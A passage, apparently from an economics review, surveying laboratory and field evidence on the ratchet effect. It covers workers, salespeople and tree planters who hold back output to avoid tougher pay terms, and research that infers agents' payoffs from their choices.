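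## Laboratory and field studies of people and firms

In theory, a patient person will refuse a small payment now to keep larger ones coming later. A laboratory is the easiest place to test whether real people do this, because the experimenter assigns everyone's payoffs and can compare them with people's choices. Nobody sees the payoffs in a workplace, so researchers can either compare behaviour under different pay rules or assume a model of how people choose and infer the payoffs from their choices.

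### Early experiments on hiding

In an early test, *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs* (Chaudhuri, 1997) paired each principal with an agent for two periods. The agent's production costs were equally likely to be high or low. The principal set an output quota at the start of each period and could not commit to the second quota in advance. It saw what the agent produced, but not the agent's costs.

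Most agents with low costs revealed them in the first period, when they should have pretended to have high costs to avoid a demanding quota in the second. The principals often failed to use what they had learned.

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, point out that the principals' behaviour may explain the agents'. High output in the first period seldom led to a higher quota, so agents had little reason to hold back. Both sides look naive, but an agent who realised that high output seldom raised the quota would have behaved just like one who never thought ahead.

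Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran a simpler game with Chinese students and with Chinese managers who had dealt with planners at work. The firm chose its output, and the planner then chose the payoff schedule for the next period. Players hid high productivity more often as they gained experience, but some still did not hide it. Multiplying the stakes by five made people play more strategically from the start.

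Some sessions described the game in terms of planners and managers, and others used neutral language. The realistic wording led the managers to play more strategically but made little difference to the students. The wording did not change anyone's payoffs, so players who cared only about maximising their payoff would have ignored it. The managers probably knew how to handle a planner but did not always recognise the same problem in abstract form.

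### Renting out a food stand

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, simplified the game further and gave it a familiar setting. Participants at a French laboratory played either a firm that owned a food stand on a campus or a talented worker who rented it. Two thirds of all workers were less talented, and a computer played their part. Each period had four steps:

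1. The firm rents out the stand for one week at a fee of 15.
2. The worker refuses, or chooses low or high output. A talented worker earns 35 from high output and 22.5 from low output.
3. The firm sees the output but not the worker's talent. It then sets a fee of 30 or 66 for the next two weeks.
4. The worker chooses again. A talented worker can now earn 70 at the low fee and 34 at the high one.

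Less talented workers refuse the high fee of 66 because they would lose money, so a firm wants to charge it only if it thinks the worker is talented. A talented worker who chooses low output in the first week gives up 12.5 for a better chance of gaining 36 later.

The talented workers first played five periods that ended after step 2, and they chose low output in 5 of the 149 contracts they accepted (3%). Once the second stage was added, those who had to stay with the same firm chose low output in the first week of 171 of 277 contracts (62%). In the second stage, when they had nothing left to hide, they went back to high output 97% of the time. Their low output in the first week was therefore mostly deliberate.

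Workers varied widely around the 62% average. Of the 14 talented workers in this treatment, nine hid their talent nearly every time after the first few periods, four never hid it, and one chose almost at random. The share who hid their talent rose from 48% in the first five periods to between 63% and 68% after that. The computer matched workers with new firms in every period, so they were learning how firms in general respond to high output rather than building a reputation with any one firm.

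The firms mostly responded as the theory predicts. They charged the high fee 92% of the time after high output and 12% after low output. At those rates, a talented worker could expect about 88 units in total from hiding and 72 from not hiding. The four who never hid therefore each gave up around €3.30 over 20 periods, in an experiment where the average participant earned €14.

With these payoffs, hiding is worthwhile only if high output raises the chance of a high fee by more than 35 percentage points, and here it raised the chance by about 80. Chaudhuri's game had different payoffs but would have had a threshold of the same kind, and principals who seldom raised their quotas may have stayed below it.

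Some firms also mistakenly charged the high fee of 66 after low output. The worker was then talented with a probability of at most one third, and charging 66 earns more on average than charging 30 only if this probability is above 45%.

The design is less informative about how a principal would learn. Charness and colleagues fixed the first fee at 15 because a firm that charged more could have discovered a worker's talent from whether the worker accepted. A learning algorithm depends on this kind of test, but the firms here could only wait for workers to reveal their talent, which workers could hide in only one way.

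### When either side can go elsewhere

Charness and colleagues repeated the experiment, first with two firms for every worker and then with two workers for every firm, and hiding almost disappeared in both cases.

| | One firm per worker | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage contracts with talented workers | 277 | 180 | 164 |
| Talented workers who hid | 62% | 0% | 12% |
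| Firms that charged the high fee after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms that charged the high fee after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |

With two firms per worker, both firms made an offer for the second stage, although only the first had seen the worker's output. Talented workers who had revealed their talent still got at least one low-fee offer in 174 of 180 cases. Whenever the first firm asked for the high fee and its rival asked for the low one, the worker left for the rival. The first firm therefore could not profit from having learned exactly which workers were talented.

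With two workers per firm, revealing talent led to the high fee, but workers had another reason to reveal it, because firms went back to workers they knew to be talented 91% of the time and to other workers 63% of the time. By a rough calculation from the published frequencies, a talented worker with a first-stage contract could expect about 69 units from revealing their talent and 62 from hiding it. One participant accounted for 11 of the 19 cases of hiding.

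Agents were about equally open in these two treatments, but for opposite reasons: they kept their rent in one and gave it up in exchange for work in the other. A principal therefore cannot tell from agents' openness whether they benefit much from the relationship.

A rival principal protects an agent from what the first principal learned earlier, so competition works differently when the parties sign only one contract and there is no earlier information to exploit. In *Hidden Information, Bargaining Power, And Efficiency*, Cabrales, Charness and Villeval (2011) let principals offer menus of contracts to agents of unknown type. According to Charness and colleagues' summary, the contracts remained inefficient when principals competed, with each agent able to choose between two of them, but became much more efficient when agents competed, with each principal able to choose among three.

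### Holding back at a real task

Workers in Charness and colleagues' experiment simply selected an output. Cardella and Depew had participants at Texas Tech University do an actual task in two work periods for a piece rate, a fixed amount per unit. They could not assign ability, so they estimated it from a separate group whose piece rate was the same in both periods regardless of output.

Other participants knew that high output in the first period would lower their rate in the second, and they produced much less in the first period than the comparison group. The difference shows how much the group held back on average, but not which individuals did so, because a slow worker and a fast worker who is holding back look the same. It also doesn't show how principals behave, because an announced rule, rather than a principal, cut the rate.

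Workers hardly held back when the pay rate depended on the output of a whole group. A worker who slows down loses pay at once, while everyone in the group benefits from keeping the higher rate, so each worker would rather let the others slow down. When Cardella and Depew let the groups talk before they started, workers held back again. A provider that based its payments on the behaviour of many patients might likewise lose its protection against hiding if the patients could agree on how to respond.

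Participants who held back in the first period were also less productive in the second, probably because they had practised less. The bandit models leave out this loss because they assume that hiding a payoff does not change it. A patient who keeps refusing a treatment in order to get a better offer might likewise never learn to manage its side effects.

### Tree planters on unfamiliar ground

A tree-planting firm pays a piece rate that depends on how hard the ground is to plant. The firm can count the trees but does not know exactly how much effort each one takes. If it judges the difficulty from the number of trees planted, planters can get a higher rate by working slowly at first.

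Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested this with real planters. The firm committed to a pay rate for one group. Another group, on similar ground, started at a trial rate and knew that the firm would raise it after a few days if they had planted less on average than the first group. Productivity was 20% to 40% lower without the commitment. The drop was smaller when planters had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, which fits the theory that the motive to hide information grows with the length of the relationship.

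*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) reports that a 2022 study by Shearer found a drop in output of around 20% when planters were told that a generous rate would fall if they earned too much. Bellemare and Shearer could measure this drop without knowing the planters' payoffs, because they needed only two similar pieces of ground and a difference in what the firm had promised. But the planters knew exactly how slow work could lead to better pay, whereas most workers have to guess, so the drop may be larger than in a workplace where the rule is unclear.

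Ordinary payroll records are harder to interpret. *On the Elasticity of Effort for Piece Rates* uses five months of records from a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Workers planted fewer trees per day when the piece rate was higher, so a simple regression implies that they work less when the firm pays them more per tree.

Suppose, for example, that a planter would need to be paid *ke*²/2 to make up for the effort of planting *e* trees, where *k* is higher on harder ground. A planter who earns *r* per tree stops when the effort of planting another would outweigh *r*, at *e* = *r*/*k*. The firm sets its rates so that planters do equally well everywhere.

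| | Easy ground | Hard ground |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost *k* | 0.0002 | 0.0003125 |
| Rate per tree | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Trees per day | 1,000 | 800 |
| Daily pay | $200 | $200 |
| Pay minus effort cost | $100 | $100 |

From one site to the other, the rate rises by 25% and output falls by 20%. Yet on either site, raising the rate by 25% would raise output by 25%. A researcher who knew how the firm sets its rates could work out *k* on each site and recover the true response. The result would depend on the assumed cost curve and on the firm having judged the ground correctly.

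An experiment can test such a model on the same kind of work. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* compares planters' daily output under piece rates and fixed wages, and finds that piece rates raised it by 20%. Planting conditions affect how strongly people respond, so the study also uses a model of effort to predict the gain under conditions outside the experiment, and estimates it to be at least 21.7%. The experiment directly supports the first figure, but the second also depends on the model being accurate under those other conditions.

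### Sales goals that follow past sales

Bojilov and colleagues studied the salesforce of CCU, Chile's largest drinks company, which has just over 600 salespeople. The company sees what each person sells but not how hard they work or how good their territory is. About 65% of the salespeople's pay depends on performance, and 80% of that part depends on sales as a percentage of a monthly goal.

Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set these goals as they saw fit. Some raised a person's goal sharply after a good month, while others barely raised it. The company then moved everyone to a formula that some of its units already used. Each goal is now 25% of last month's sales, plus 15% of the month before, 10% of the month before that, and 50% of the same month a year earlier.

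Suppose a salesperson who normally sells 1,000 units a month, exactly meeting their goal, sells 1,100 in one month, or 110% of the goal. The next three monthly goals rise by 25, 15 and 10 units, and the goal a year later rises by 50. If sales return to normal, the percentages in those months fall by about 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 5 points, which together cancel the 10-point gain. A patient salesperson would therefore earn almost nothing extra from the part of their pay tied to goals.

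The change made goals less sensitive to past sales for some salespeople and more sensitive for others, depending on their previous supervisor. Bojilov and colleagues compared how the sales of these groups changed. They estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales twice as much as going from an average level to a high one.

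They also estimate that ending ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but treat this as an upper bound because the company would have to promise never to use past sales again. If it kept that promise, the company would know less about what each territory can produce and would pay more commission for sales that took little effort. The estimates do not measure the effect on profit.

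Daily records from after the change also suggest that salespeople held back. The table compares daily sales with sales on days when the salesperson had reached less than 80% of the monthly goal.

| Share of the monthly goal already reached | Change in daily sales |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | −8.3% |
| 90–100% | −11.8% |
| 100–110% | −18.1% |
| 110–120% | −23.4% |
| Over 120% | −27.0% |

Fear of higher goals may explain only part of this slowdown. Commission follows an S-shaped curve and stops rising at 125% of the goal, so people near that point also have less to gain in the current month. But the cap is a poor explanation for the drop below 100%, where an S-shaped curve would normally still be getting steeper.

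An earlier experiment at the same company helps separate the two motives. In 2013, Brahm and Poblete raised the goal for one product category and lowered it for another. Salespeople whose supervisors did not ratchet sold more in the category with the lower goal, where effort now paid better. Those with strongly ratcheting supervisors did the opposite. The experiment measured how people divided their effort between products, but not how much effort they withheld in total.

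Other field evidence is mixed. In a 2016 study by Macartney, described by Bojilov and colleagues, schools earned bonuses for exceeding targets based on their pupils' earlier scores. Pupils' results fell in a way that fits teachers holding back, though Macartney could not identify individual teachers in the data. In 1999, Allen and Lueck found little sign of ratcheting in farm leases. Competition between landowners may have prevented it, as in the food-stand experiment, but Cardella and Depew also suggest that the leases may not have differed in ways that would reveal it.

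### Working back from behaviour to payoffs

These studies measure how a pay rule affects output, which is often all a principal needs to know. Designing an untried rule usually requires estimating the agent's payoffs, which requires a model of how people choose.

In 2011, Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair built such a model for the salesforce of a contact-lens maker that could see sales but not effort. A salesperson close to a quota has more to gain from another sale than one who has no hope of reaching it. Misra and Nair used such differences to estimate how much each person disliked effort, and then designed a plan without quotas. The firm adopted the plan, and both behaviour and revenue changed in the predicted direction. Predicting the effects of a new plan is a much harder test of a model than fitting past data. But revenue can rise for other reasons after a change of plan, and a correct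 prediction for one plan does not prove that the estimates are right for every other plan.

Uber records when each driver works and what an hour of driving pays. Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen used such records in 2019 to estimate drivers' reservation wages, the lowest pay they would accept to work in a given hour. A driver's reservation wage corresponds to the minimum incentive for driving in the payment game.

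A driver's reservation wage may differ from one Tuesday evening to the next, so the model has to separate a driver's usual preferences from temporary circumstances. The estimates show that reservation wages vary a great deal over time, so drivers benefit greatly from choosing their own hours. The estimates assume that drivers compare expected pay with the value of their time. If a driver instead went home after earning a fixed amount each day, each early finish would wrongly appear in the estimates as a sudden rise in the value of the driver's time.

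An auction can reveal costs before the work begins. Kelsey Jack's 2013 study in Malawi examined contracts that paid landholders to plant trees and keep them alive. Some landholders bid for a contract, and the lowest bidders won. Others received contracts by lottery at a set payment. The organisation could count surviving trees but could not see each landholder's cost of looking after them. Landholders who won their contracts by bidding kept more trees alive, which suggests that the bids contained information about these costs.

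The comparison requires only that people with low bids tend to be better suited to the work. This could hold even if bidders misunderstood the auction and bid the wrong amounts, as long as their bids were still in roughly the right order. An organisation that wanted to use the bids to predict how many people would accept a different payment would need each bid to equal the bidder's true cost.

In 2002, Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi published a study of urban transport in France. Like the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model, local authorities could see an operator's costs but not how efficient it was or how hard it worked. Some contracts reimbursed the operator's costs, while others paid a fixed price. Gagnepain and Ivaldi assumed that operators choose how hard to cut costs according to how much of the savings they keep. An operator that is reimbursed in full keeps none, so in their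 model it makes no effort to cut costs, and they count any excess cost they cannot explain with data on the network as inefficiency.

If managers on reimbursed contracts work hard out of professional pride, the model will attribute the results to efficient operations, and so overstate what the authority could gain by switching them to a fixed price. Cost records alone cannot rule this out, because interpreting them requires the model's assumption about effort.

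### People who are not consistent maximisers

The learning algorithms that need the fewest rounds assume that agents never choose wrongly. In the practice periods of the food-stand experiment, talented workers only had to compare 35 with 22.5 or with nothing, and they still chose wrongly in 7 of 151 cases (4.6%). At that rate, a halving search of 14 offers would include at least one mistake about half the time.

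People also change their behavior as they learn how the principal works. A provider that studied new patients might find that most chose sincerely, as about half of the talented workers did at first, and conclude that its estimates were reliable. Some of those patients would later notice that refusals lead to better offers. A principal that stops checking after an early search would miss this change.

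Experience on the job may matter more than schooling in understanding a pay scheme. The Chilean salespeople responded to new goal-setting rules at once, and those with a higher education responded no differently from the rest. Most had had years to learn how goals followed sales. Bojilov and colleagues contrast them with the newly hired warehouse workers in a 2024 study by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, who found it hard to work out how today's output would affect tomorrow's pay. New workers who fail to respond to a complicated scheme may not have understood it yet, and a principal that mistook this for high effort costs would raise its payments unnecessarily.
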